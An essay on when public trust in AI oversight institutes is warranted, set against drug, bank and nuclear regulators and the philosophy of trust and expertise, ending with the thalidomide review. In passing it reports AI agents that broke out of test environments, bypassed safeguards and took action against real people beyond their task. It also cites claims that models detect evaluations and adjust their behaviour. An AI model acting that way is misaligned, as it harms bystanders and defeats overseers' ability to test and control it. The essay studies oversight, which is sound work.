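# When public trust in AI overseers is warranted, and how oversight institutions lose it

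## Who oversees AI, and how drug, bank and nuclear regulators work

AI overseers are institutions, run by people, that examine advanced AI systems on the public's behalf. (Some researchers also use "overseer" for an AI system that supervises another, which is a different subject.) The oldest of the government institutes dates only from November 2023. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. They report their findings to the developer, the government and sometimes the public.

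An ordinary person cannot do this work or check it. Many of the tests happen before release, when outsiders have no access to the model. The tests require specialists and a lot of computing power, and some of the results would be dangerous to publish in full. Avoiding the product doesn't help much either, because an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with a browser or other software, can harm people who have never used one. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed to agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. So people end up relying on testers, roughly as they do when they take medicine.

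### The institutions in December 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it in February 2025. It tests frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and researches safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with building test software that safety non-profits elsewhere have adopted. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department name may be out of date, since the MPs' committee for this field now examines a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Either way, AISI is part of central government but is not a regulator, and it cannot order a firm to hand over a model or hold one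 back.

The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change followed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The White House uses the new phrase for AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains, so the centre's work is not limited to machines cleverer than people.

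CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, though its staff now also report informally to the White House. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. It also helps industry write voluntary standards and represents American interests abroad against what the government considers unnecessary foreign regulation. These duties do not make it a regulator. The official description calls it industry's "primary point of contact" within government, an unusual position for a body that people count on to examine the same industry.

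The European Union's AI Office is the exception. It is a regulator, though it is a department of the European Commission, the EU's political executive, and not a separate agency. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, require changes and impose fines.

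Other countries mostly followed the British pattern. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten of them, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. Several belong to a network that, according to NIST, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and publishes shared advice on testing. These bodies do research and testing but do not license models.

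Third-party evaluators work outside both AI developers and government. The best known is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Among other things, it measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Apollo Research in London looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers. These evaluators answer to their boards and funders, have no regulatory powers, and test an unreleased model only when its developer invites them.

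More such work is planned in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### One model, from access to report

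Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model in six weeks. Practice varies between firms and evaluators, but an outside evaluation goes roughly like this.

1. The developer offers access. It chooses which model to share, when, and with whom. President Trump has asked firms to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the request is voluntary. The administration settled its testing framework in August 2026 and had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so for a time the public could not even read the procedure. Access for the British depends on the firms' goodwill and, it turned out, on Washington's. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, described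 a request that OpenAI and Anthropic let American officials go first, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month on which Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By 11 October the administration had reportedly withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). At this step the public takes the developer's word that the model it shares is the one it will sell, and that it is not already using a stronger one internally that no outsider has seen.

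2. The two sides settle terms: how many days the testers get, whether they can read the model's written reasoning, what they may publish. One term matters more than it may seem to. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who wants to know what a model is able to do needs a version without those refusals. The agreements are mostly private. The public has to accept both parties' assurance that the access was good enough to support the conclusions.

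3. The evaluators decide what to test. CAISSI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For cyber risk, testers typically give an agent a simulated network and record how far into an attack it gets. For biology they may run an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who attempt it without. The method is still unsettled: CAISSI has a draft guide to uplift studies out for public comment until 22 February 2027. A danger that nobody put on the list will not turn up in the results, and here the public depends on the evaluators' judgement of which dangers count.

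4. The evaluators run the tests. A low score is hard to read. It may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. A model may also behave differently because it is under test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust to it, and that even full access to a model's internal parameters and training records does not solve this. And a test can itself do harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and rethought how it designs tests, as it recounts in AISI's *Building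 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The public takes the evaluators' word that they tried hard enough, and that nothing escaped.

5. The developer sees the results, usually before anyone outside. There is a good reason for this, since it can then repair a weakness before criminals read about it. It may also dispute a finding or ask the evaluators to leave out details. Readers of the final text cannot tell whether a missing passage was hazardous or merely embarrassing.

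6. Somebody publishes, or nobody does. Developers normally release a long document with a new model, often called a system card, in which they summarise outside tests alongside their own. The evaluator may put out a separate report. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The decision to release remains the developer's. If it announces that it has fixed the problem the testers found, the public again takes its word, unless the testers went back and checked.

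An institute can test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without the developer's permission and without showing the developer a draft. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another evaluation followed, of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. But unless the developer shares the model early, testing begins when copies are already in circulation and no one can recall them.

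### Drugs, banks and reactors

A drug regulator decides whether a medicine can be sold before it goes on the market. In the United States, a company first tests a new medicine in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people. Human trials usually run in three phases. The first looks for safe doses in a few dozen volunteers, the second looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. The company pays for these trials and either runs them or hires someone who does. It then submits the raw data to the FDA, whose own doctors and statisticians reanalyze them while inspectors visit trial sites and factories. A standard review of a new drug takes about ten months once the agency has accepted the application. To win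 approval, the company must provide substantial evidence that the drug works and adequate evidence that it is safe for its intended use. After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects and can demand new warnings or take the drug off the market.

A bank needs a licence to open, and supervisors then examine it for as long as it exists, rather than approving each of its products. They check how much of its own money it holds against losses, how good its loans are, whether it could meet a rush of withdrawals and whether its managers are competent. At the largest American banks, examiners work all year. They give the bank a rating from 1 to 5, which the law forbids it to publish. Most of their demands for repairs are also confidential. The usual justification is that news of a weakness could start a run and bring down a bank that might have recovered. Depositors can see some of the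 work, such as formal enforcement orders and the results of annual stress tests, in which supervisors calculate how large banks would fare in an imagined recession, but they have to rely on the supervisors' judgment for the rest.

Nuclear regulators license and inspect each plant. To build and run a reactor in the United States, a company must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a long safety analysis, that the design can withstand a specified range of accidents. Inspectors monitor construction. Once the plant is running, resident inspectors work on site and can enter the control room, and the commission can order a shutdown. A first operating licence lasts up to 40 years. Some scholars want to place a similar burden of proof on AI developers, an approach they call "affirmative safety". A developer would have to demonstrate that it keeps certain risks below a threshold fixed in advance,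 and the state would not have to prove danger.

### Where the comparison is weak

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including that proposal. The differences that recur in these works are that AI is software and hard to monitor, that it develops very fast, that private companies built it whereas states built the bomb, and that there is no agreement on its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many of these objections come from writing about weapons and treaties. The works on domestic safety rules for reactors, aircraft, medicines and finance are more hopeful. Hatz thinks an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know which nuclear policy would not work for AI and why. That seems right, and it applies to analogies with drug and bank regulation as well.

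The most serious difference is probably that AI has no agreed measure of safety. Drug regulators can count deaths and recoveries in a trial, bank supervisors can check capital ratios, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Nobody knows how to turn a model's score on a hacking test into a comparable figure for harm. The difficulty is worst for general-purpose systems. Rost reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, most of them narrow tools whose performance its reviewers could still assess, and none using generative AI.

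AI overseers also have less time to review a product than drug regulators do. AISI found that leading open-weight models now trail closed frontier models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a regulator reviewed a closed model at the FDA's pace, anyone could download a model about as capable before the review ended. Developers also change models after release, which a drug company cannot do to a pill without going back to the regulator.

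Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, whereas the FDA approves around fifty new drugs a year and American supervisors can compare one bank with more than four thousand others. An AI evaluator therefore has few cases from which to learn what is normal, and if it falls out with one company, it loses access to much of the field.

Finally, most AI institutes cannot forbid anything. A drug that fails FDA review stays off the market, but a worrying result from AISI or CAISI is only advice, which the developer can ignore. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but it has had them in full for only a few months. Britain may move in the same direction. In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that ministers had proposed a clause to let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems.

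## Trust, trustworthiness and when trust is warranted

The public takes somebody's word at nearly every step of an AI evaluation. Whether it should depends partly on what trust is. Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy, and much of the later work starts from her distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them.

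### Trust and mere reliance

In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time. In another of her examples, which is closer to regulation, somebody has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They still rely on the shop but no longer trust it because, on Baier's account, they have lost confidence in other people's good will. Trusting people means giving them an opportunity to harm you and expecting that they won't take it.

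*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", though later philosophers often credit her with the view that a breach of trust is always a betrayal. "Let down" suits institutions better. A tester who carelessly misses a dangerous ability has let people down, but it would be odd to call that betrayal.

But it is awkward to look for good will in an official, since a bank examiner, for example, need not have any feelings about depositors. The political theorist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), replaced good will with interests. On his account, I trust you when I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our dealings to continue. My interest is then "encapsulated" in yours. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley proposed an account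 based on commitment instead of feelings or incentives. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague habitually brings too much lunch and you have got used to eating what is left. If she finishes it herself one day, she has not broken your trust, because you relied on her but she never undertook to feed you.

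None of these accounts is generally accepted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports "substantial philosophical disagreement about what trust is", and *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) keeps Hawley's commitments but denies that trust is a form of reliance. Hawley's version seems the most useful for overseers because their commitments are mostly in writing, in statutes and published lists of duties, where people can look them up. Trusting an overseer then means relying on it to meet a commitment without checking the work oneself.

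It also matters what people trust the overseer with. Baier analysed trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it, because nobody left the decoration to him. "Do you trust AISI?" is similarly incomplete. Someone might trust it to report test results accurately but not to decide how much danger to accept in return for a better model. Baier added that, where trust is proper, the trusted party has had some chance to accept it or to warn people against it. If the public expects an institute to stop dangerous models and it has no power to do so, the institute should therefore tell them.

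### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and no one else. Politicians often talk about rebuilding trust as if any increase would be an improvement, but she says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Her example is the people who trusted Bernard Madoff too much and gave their savings to his fraudulent investment fund.

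People have to judge trustworthiness matter by matter. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, quotes O'Neill on what to look for: "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". Whether an overseer has these qualities doesn't depend on whether the public trusts it. Public trust is warranted when the people who give it have good evidence that the overseer is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

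Baier would have accepted less, since she thought reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. That standard is enough for sharing a library with strangers, but it looks too weak for a body that tells a country whether a piece of software can help someone make a biological weapon. Most people know nothing about such a body, so they lack grounds for suspicion only because they are uninformed.

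Writers on AI tend to blur "trust" and "trustworthiness". *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, notes that researchers have used "trustworthiness" both for a real attribute of the trusted party and for other people's perception of it. The difference matters in practice because a government could increase perceived trustworthiness by advertising, without becoming more trustworthy.

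### Can anyone trust an institution?

Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust institutions. On Baier's account, it is hard to see how an agency could have good will towards anybody, though its staff could. Hardin doubted that citizens could often trust a government in his sense, since they know too little about the officials and their incentives. At best, they could expect it to go on behaving as it had. According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), Hawley thought that the distinction between trust and reliance, though important between persons, does not apply to groups. Bennett accepts that Hawley shifted the burden of proof to people who want to keep the idea of trusting groups, but thinks they can meet it. On Bennett's view, to trust someone is to rely on them because one judges favourably how they reason about what to do, and above all their commitments. Groups can have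 commitments too. O'Neill's questions about competence, honesty and reliability apply to an institution as easily as to a person.

Whether Hawley was right matters less than one might expect. If so, people can replace "trust" with "reliance" and still ask whether they have good evidence that the institute will do what it has committed to doing. But they would lose the idea that an institution can wrong those who depend on it, which seems a real loss. When agents in an AISI test took action against real people, those people had grounds for complaint against AISI, even if no single employee there had meant them harm.

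### The argument for trusting what one cannot check

The case for warranted trust in overseers can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. The public cannot check an overseer's technical findings.
2. It can check some facts about the overseer.
3. Some of those facts are evidence of whether the findings are reliable.
4. So people without expertise can have warranted trust in the findings.

The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. The standard reply, in Goldman's *Experts* (2001), is that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim may have different reasons for believing that the expert's reasons are good. A patient who cannot read a scan may still know that the radiologist trained for years and has usually been right. Goldman also distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. An expert has many true beliefs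 about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. The layperson has to judge from visible facts whether a reputed expert is a real one.

The public usually cannot check the findings at first, but some can be checked later. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Only astronomers can assess it today, but anyone in the street will be able to on the day. Similarly, if an AI institute warns that a model can break into company networks and criminals then use it to do so, everybody finds out that the institute was right. But the most useful warnings are never confirmed in this way. When the developer repairs the weakness and nothing happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the warning prevented an attack or was a false alarm. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) makes a similar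 point about car mechanics, whose customers can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

It is harder to say whether the public can check useful facts about the overseer. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, the opinion of people who assess experts (including whoever awarded their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He assumes a dispute that outsiders can watch, but in AI there often isn't one, because only the developer and one or two evaluators have tested the model. If a developer and an evaluator argue in public, people can notice whether one answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman counts that as some evidence of expertise, though he warns that well-coached speakers can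 give the same impression.

Evidence about interests is easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor only the drugs they already think promising, so this doesn't prove that their researchers biased the results. But a reader who knows nothing about oncology can find out who sponsored a study and take that into account.

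The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), is more optimistic than Goldman. She proposes four criteria and says that applying them to climate change, her test case, is "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web". First, people should look at the speakers' credentials in the relevant field. Second, they should look for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Third, they should ask whether the speakers answer criticism or merely repeat themselves, and whether they submit their work to review and share their data. Fourth, they should ask whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

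Anderson's method suits climate science unusually well because the field has thousands of researchers and decades of published work. An unreleased AI model has neither, so often nobody can say whether experts agree about it. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree, but people whose bank or hospital already uses a model are exposed to it while they wait. Willingness to share data is also a poor test when some of the data would help an attacker. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, defends most of Anderson's criteria against her critics, but concedes that few laypeople can use surveys of the scientific literature, and that credentials don't settle much when several disciplines claim the same question. Security specialists, biologists and machine-learning researchers could all claim to be the experts on a dangerous model. Anderson's questions about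 honesty and about how a body answers its critics apply better to AI institutes than her questions about credentials and consensus.

### What a pass is worth

Some arithmetic shows why it matters so much which overseer people have. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a sound overseer passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones. The probability that a model is dangerous, given that it has passed, follows from Bayes' rule:

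P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ [P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

With the sound overseer's figures, the chance that a passed model is dangerous is 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9), or 0.02 ÷ 0.875, which is about 2.3%, down from 10% before the review. A lax overseer passes the same share of safe models but 80% of the dangerous ones, so its pass lowers the risk only to about 8.6%. If an overseer passes everything, the risk stays at 10%. The calculation is easier to follow with a thousand models, of which a hundred are dangerous.

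| Overseer | Dangerous models passed | Safe models passed | All passes | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 875 | 2.3% |
| Lax | 80 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 935 | 8.6% |
| Passes everything | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The sound overseer and the lax one look much the same from outside. The sound one passes 87.5% of models and the lax one 93.5%, a difference nobody could spot in a year with twenty releases. Someone who thinks the overseer is equally likely to be either one should put the risk after a pass at about 5.5%. Evidence of trustworthiness is useful even to someone who will never read a test report, because good evidence that the overseer is the sound one would lower that estimate to 2.3%.

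If a second overseer also passes the model, and it is equally sound and makes its mistakes independently, the risk falls again, to about 0.5%. If it simply repeats the first overseer's verdict, the risk stays at 2.3%. Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to go along with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. This holds whether the second expert goes along always or only 40% of the time. Goldman calls such an expert a "non-discriminating reflector".

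This applies in part to evaluators even if they don't copy each other. Many use the same test software, some of it AISI's, and a model that recognises one evaluator's test may well recognise another's. If two evaluators tend to miss the same problems, a pass from both is weaker evidence than it appears, and the public has little way to tell how much weaker.

### Signs that anyone can copy

Levy's objection concerns the link between the visible facts and reliability. He agrees that credentials, consensus and track records are good signs of expertise and that people use them, but he denies that people can use them to work out whom to trust if they don't already know.

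Levy argues that the signs can be copied. Organised climate sceptics have set up their own institutions and prizes, and they had allies with excellent credentials, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Tobacco companies paid for real research into the rarer causes of lung cancer. Levy also argues that even an honest use of the signs takes knowledge that laypeople lack. Consensus counts only if the experts reached it independently enough, and how much scientists should defer to one another varies from field to field. Money can corrupt, but university scientists also depend on grants, and it takes some expertise to say why one kind of funding is worse than another. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pronounce on a field outside their own. Levy thinks a layperson who tries to judge between rival experts is doing much the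 same thing, with less training.

In his view, people use these signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust its guests. If that existing trust is misplaced, checking credentials more carefully won't help.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that citizens will work through a checklist, but it is less damaging to the argument about overseers. Levy is mostly concerned with technical facts and with long-running disputes in which one side may be working hard to deceive. Whether an institute can compel a firm to hand over a model is a matter of law, and a journalist can look it up. Citizens also don't have to do all the checking themselves. MPs, courts, reporters and rival researchers can do some of it, and Goldman ends his paper by asking what sort of intermediaries would help.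 People then have to trust the intermediaries, but a citizen who relies on several of them, with different interests and sources, is in a better position than one who relies on the institute alone.

A sign is more useful the harder it is for a lax overseer to produce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of sound overseers and 90% of lax ones have an advisory board of professors. Someone who starts with even odds and learns of the board should become barely more confident that the overseer is sound, and the risk after a pass falls only from 5.5% to 5.4%. Suppose also that 60% of sound overseers, but only 10% of lax ones, have published a finding that cost a powerful developer money. Someone who starts with the same even odds and learns of such a finding should be about 86% confident that the overseer is sound, and the risk after a pass falls to about 3.2%.

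The real figures are hard to know, and Levy is right that ordinary people don't know them. Finding out whether fees from industry make a regulator lax, for example, requires comparing outcomes under regulators with and without such fees, and there is a good deal of evidence of this kind from drugs, banking and nuclear power. Levy notes that when trade outgrew personal acquaintance, societies developed substitutes for personal reputation, such as trade associations and stock exchanges, so that strangers could judge whom to deal with. As a remedy, he wants an equivalent for knowledge, so that the signs people already go by match reliability more closely. For AI overseers, that could mean rules that make it difficult for a body to look independent without being so.

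### Hard cases

A nuclear regulator whose inspectors cannot follow a safety analysis is not competent, and so not trustworthy, even if the public trusts it and no reactor in the country has ever failed. Its clean record would be luck, and a failure could still happen at any time. It is harder to say whether that record gives the public good evidence that the regulator is trustworthy.

A spotless record is weak evidence that an overseer is sound when it has judged only a few cases. In the invented example, suppose that half of the dangerous models that reach the market cause an accident the public notices. Over ten models, an overseer that passes everything has about a 60% chance of a spotless record, and a sound one has about a 90% chance, so a spotless record favours the sound overseer only slightly. Over a hundred models, the chances are about 0.6% and 37%, and a spotless record is strong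 evidence. A drug regulator reviews a hundred new products in about two years. An AI institute may take much longer, and the models will have changed in the meantime.

Goldman regards track records as perhaps the best evidence a layperson can get, because experts often pick the right answer from thousands of possibilities, which is hard to do by luck. A doctor who finds the right drug among tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. But an overseer's verdict is either "safe" or "dangerous", and in the example an overseer that always says "safe" is right 90% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the sound one. Anyone judging an AI institute by its record would do better to look at how many dangerous models it caught than at how often it was right.

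In the opposite case, people distrust a sound regulator. The regulator is still trustworthy, because distrust doesn't make it less competent. Whether the public is wrong to distrust it depends on the evidence they have. If the regulator works in secret, people may be reasonable to distrust it even though its findings are correct. They still lose out, because they treat every approved model as a 10% risk when the true figure is 2.3%, and may turn down a medicine or tool that would have helped them. Bennett adds that some communities have good reasons to be wary. Expert institutions have long excluded them, so agreement among experts may look to them like one group protecting itself. A regulator in this position has to produce evidence that those people can use, as well as reach correct findings.

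An oversight body may also produce sound findings but be unable to protect anyone. Bennett's work on public health advice helps with this case by separating three things that people confuse: believing what experts tell you, staking something important on what they will do, and following their advice about what you should do. In his example, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer accepts her doctor's account of the disease and the possible treatments without seeking a second opinion. When the doctor recommends one treatment, she may reasonably hesitate, because the right choice also depends on what matters to her, and the doctor may not understand that.

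A voluntary AI institute can deserve the first kind of trust without deserving the second. A person may be right to believe an AISI report but wrong to assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. In the invented example, the sound overseer identifies 80 of the 100 dangerous models. If developers release everything regardless, 10% of the models on the market are dangerous, the same share as without testing. That share falls to about 6.4% if developers hold back half of the models that fail, and to 2.3% if they hold back all of them.

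An institute that recommends releasing a model is asking the public to trust its priorities as well as its measurements. Testers can measure how far a model gets into a simulated network, but whether it is safe enough to release also depends on how much people would gain from it and who would bear the harm. Expertise in testing doesn't settle those questions.

### Trust in AI as trust in its regulators

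*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that whether people should trust the overseer is also the right question to ask about trust in AI itself. Knowles and Richards were objecting to research that treated trust in AI as a relationship between a user and a particular product, which better explanations of the product could improve.

Knowles and Richards say that most people don't choose the AI that affects them. Banks, employers and governments apply it to them, often without their knowledge, so public distrust puts little pressure on the companies that make it. People also can't assess each system, because there are too many and the work is too technical. They can only form a view of AI as a whole. Knowles and Richards call this "AI-as-an-institution", by which they mean the rules that organisations have to follow and the means of enforcing them, not the companies.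 If people distrust AI, it is because they can see how weak those rules are.

Knowles and Richards, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, argue that the public would trust AI more if regulation visibly worked. People trust a large, impersonal system when it has signs they recognise (such as a doctor's white coat), when it punishes those who break its norms, and when somebody in it has the power to act and is subject to checks. They see this through the conduct of the system's representatives, which sociologists call "facework". An inspector who publicly announces the withdrawal of a harmful product is doing good facework, whereas companies that certify themselves, each in its own way, are doing it badly. Explaining to the public how a model works is also bad facework, because it suggests that citizens are supposed to judge the model for themselves. Citizens instead need "the sanction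 of authority" from expert auditors who can examine AI and enforce their decisions.

Knowles and Richards are persuasive about where public trust has to rest, but less so about when it is deserved. Their model explains how trust grows, but trust would grow in much the same way if the auditors were incompetent and merely appeared active. They do say that certificates must reflect genuine auditing, and that the system should have checks that don't depend on anyone's benevolence. But the public mostly sees the facework, so Levy's problem applies to regulators too, and people need some way to tell a working regulator from a good imitation. Knowles and Richards also decline to define "trustworthy", because they think the AI community must work out a definition as the rules develop. Mehrotra and colleagues found that people with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it comes to mean, and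 in AI those people may well include the firms under examination.

Some of Knowles and Richards's advice is also out of date. In 2021 they wanted representatives to reassure people that AI was under human control and that its intelligence worked only in very specific contexts. That was true of much of the AI of the time, but it is untrue of the general-purpose agents that AISI now tests, some of which have acted outside the limits of their task. An official who repeated it today would be gaining trust by misleading people. Many people also now use AI knowingly and can judge for themselves whether it writes a decent letter. They can't judge from that experience whether the same model could help with a cyberattack, so Knowles and Richards's argument still holds for the dangers that overseers test for.

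Another difficulty is how much the overseers' approval covers. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, agree that the public needs an outside signal, but doubt that regulation and tests before release can supply it. Firms may treat the legal minimum as the most they need to do. Tests before release measure how a model performs in controlled conditions, but people care about what happens once a hospital or school is using it. The paper proposes supplementing regulation with independent certification based on the results of AI systems in real use. This would cover more of what people want to know, but they cannot check the certifier's work either, so they would need the same kind of evidence about the certifier as about the regulator.

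Most of the present institutes cannot enforce a decision about a model, so by Knowles and Richards's standard they could not give the sanction of authority even if their testing were perfect. The EU's AI Office can enforce such decisions, but the public has very little record to judge it by.

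## Expertise and where overseers get it

O'Neill puts competence first among the things to look for, and an honest, independent overseer is of little use without it. An overseer's expertise is the ability to judge the evidence a firm presents and to notice what is missing. Noticing what is missing is usually harder, because the firm decides what to send, and a reviewer who checks only those pages may find nothing wrong.

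Credentials are evidence of expertise, but someone with a doctorate in the right subject can still miss a badly designed test. Expertise also differs from access to information. An examiner may have every file and not know which one matters, while a good reviewer with too little information can at least recognize that it is insufficient, as the FDA's reviewer did with thalidomide.

### Thalidomide

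In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency on 1 August. Kelsey recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors wanted to give a newcomer an easy case and expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The agency had twelve or thirteen medical officers to review new drugs, some of them half-time. At the time, a company had to show only that its drug was safe. If the FDA raised no objection within sixty days, the drug could go on sale.

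Kelsey reviewed the file with two colleagues. Lee Geismar, a chemist who had trained in Germany, read the original German papers and found mistakes in Merrell's translations. Jiro Oyama, a pharmacologist, thought the animal results looked good but asked how much of the drug the animals had absorbed. If a large dose passes straight through a rat, the rat's survival is weak evidence that the drug is safe for a person who absorbs it. Kelsey reviewed the human studies, about thirty doctors' reports, and found many of them closer to testimonials than to trials. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, described one passage as "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

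Kelsey's formal qualifications would not have shown everything she knew. In the early 1950s she had worked for a medical journal, where she and other reviewers kept an informal list of authors who repeatedly sent in poor papers. At the FDA, she recognised many of those names among the doctors who ran trials for drug companies.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that Kelsey asked Merrell for better clinical studies and rejected the second set too. Early in 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after long use of thalidomide. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. Kelsey asked the company to question every doctor who had kept patients on the drug for about four months. Murray went to Europe and came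 back suggesting that poor diet might be to blame, and Kelsey asked for documentation. In April the company also argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people could not easily kill themselves with it.

Kelsey also asked what the drug did in pregnancy. In the 1940s she had helped show that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, which adult rabbits broke down very quickly. A drug that damaged an adult's nerves within months might therefore do more harm to a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had only a study of women in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to run another but offered to add a warning to the label. In September 1961 the company brought its own investigators to a meeting to press its case. They stopped criticizing the FDA when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

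On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide after reports of birth defects. Kelsey admitted that she was very surprised, as she had not predicted missing limbs. She had objected because nobody had shown the drug to be safe, and a reviewer can tell that a company hasn't looked for a harm even without foreseeing it.

She also lacked facts that no amount of expertise could have supplied. European labels already carried a warning about nerve damage, but the FDA didn't know. Merrell had named thirty or forty investigators, but it had given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors, partly as advance publicity. The FDA didn't get the full list until April 1962. It eventually found about seventeen affected births in the United States and traced roughly half of them to tablets from abroad.

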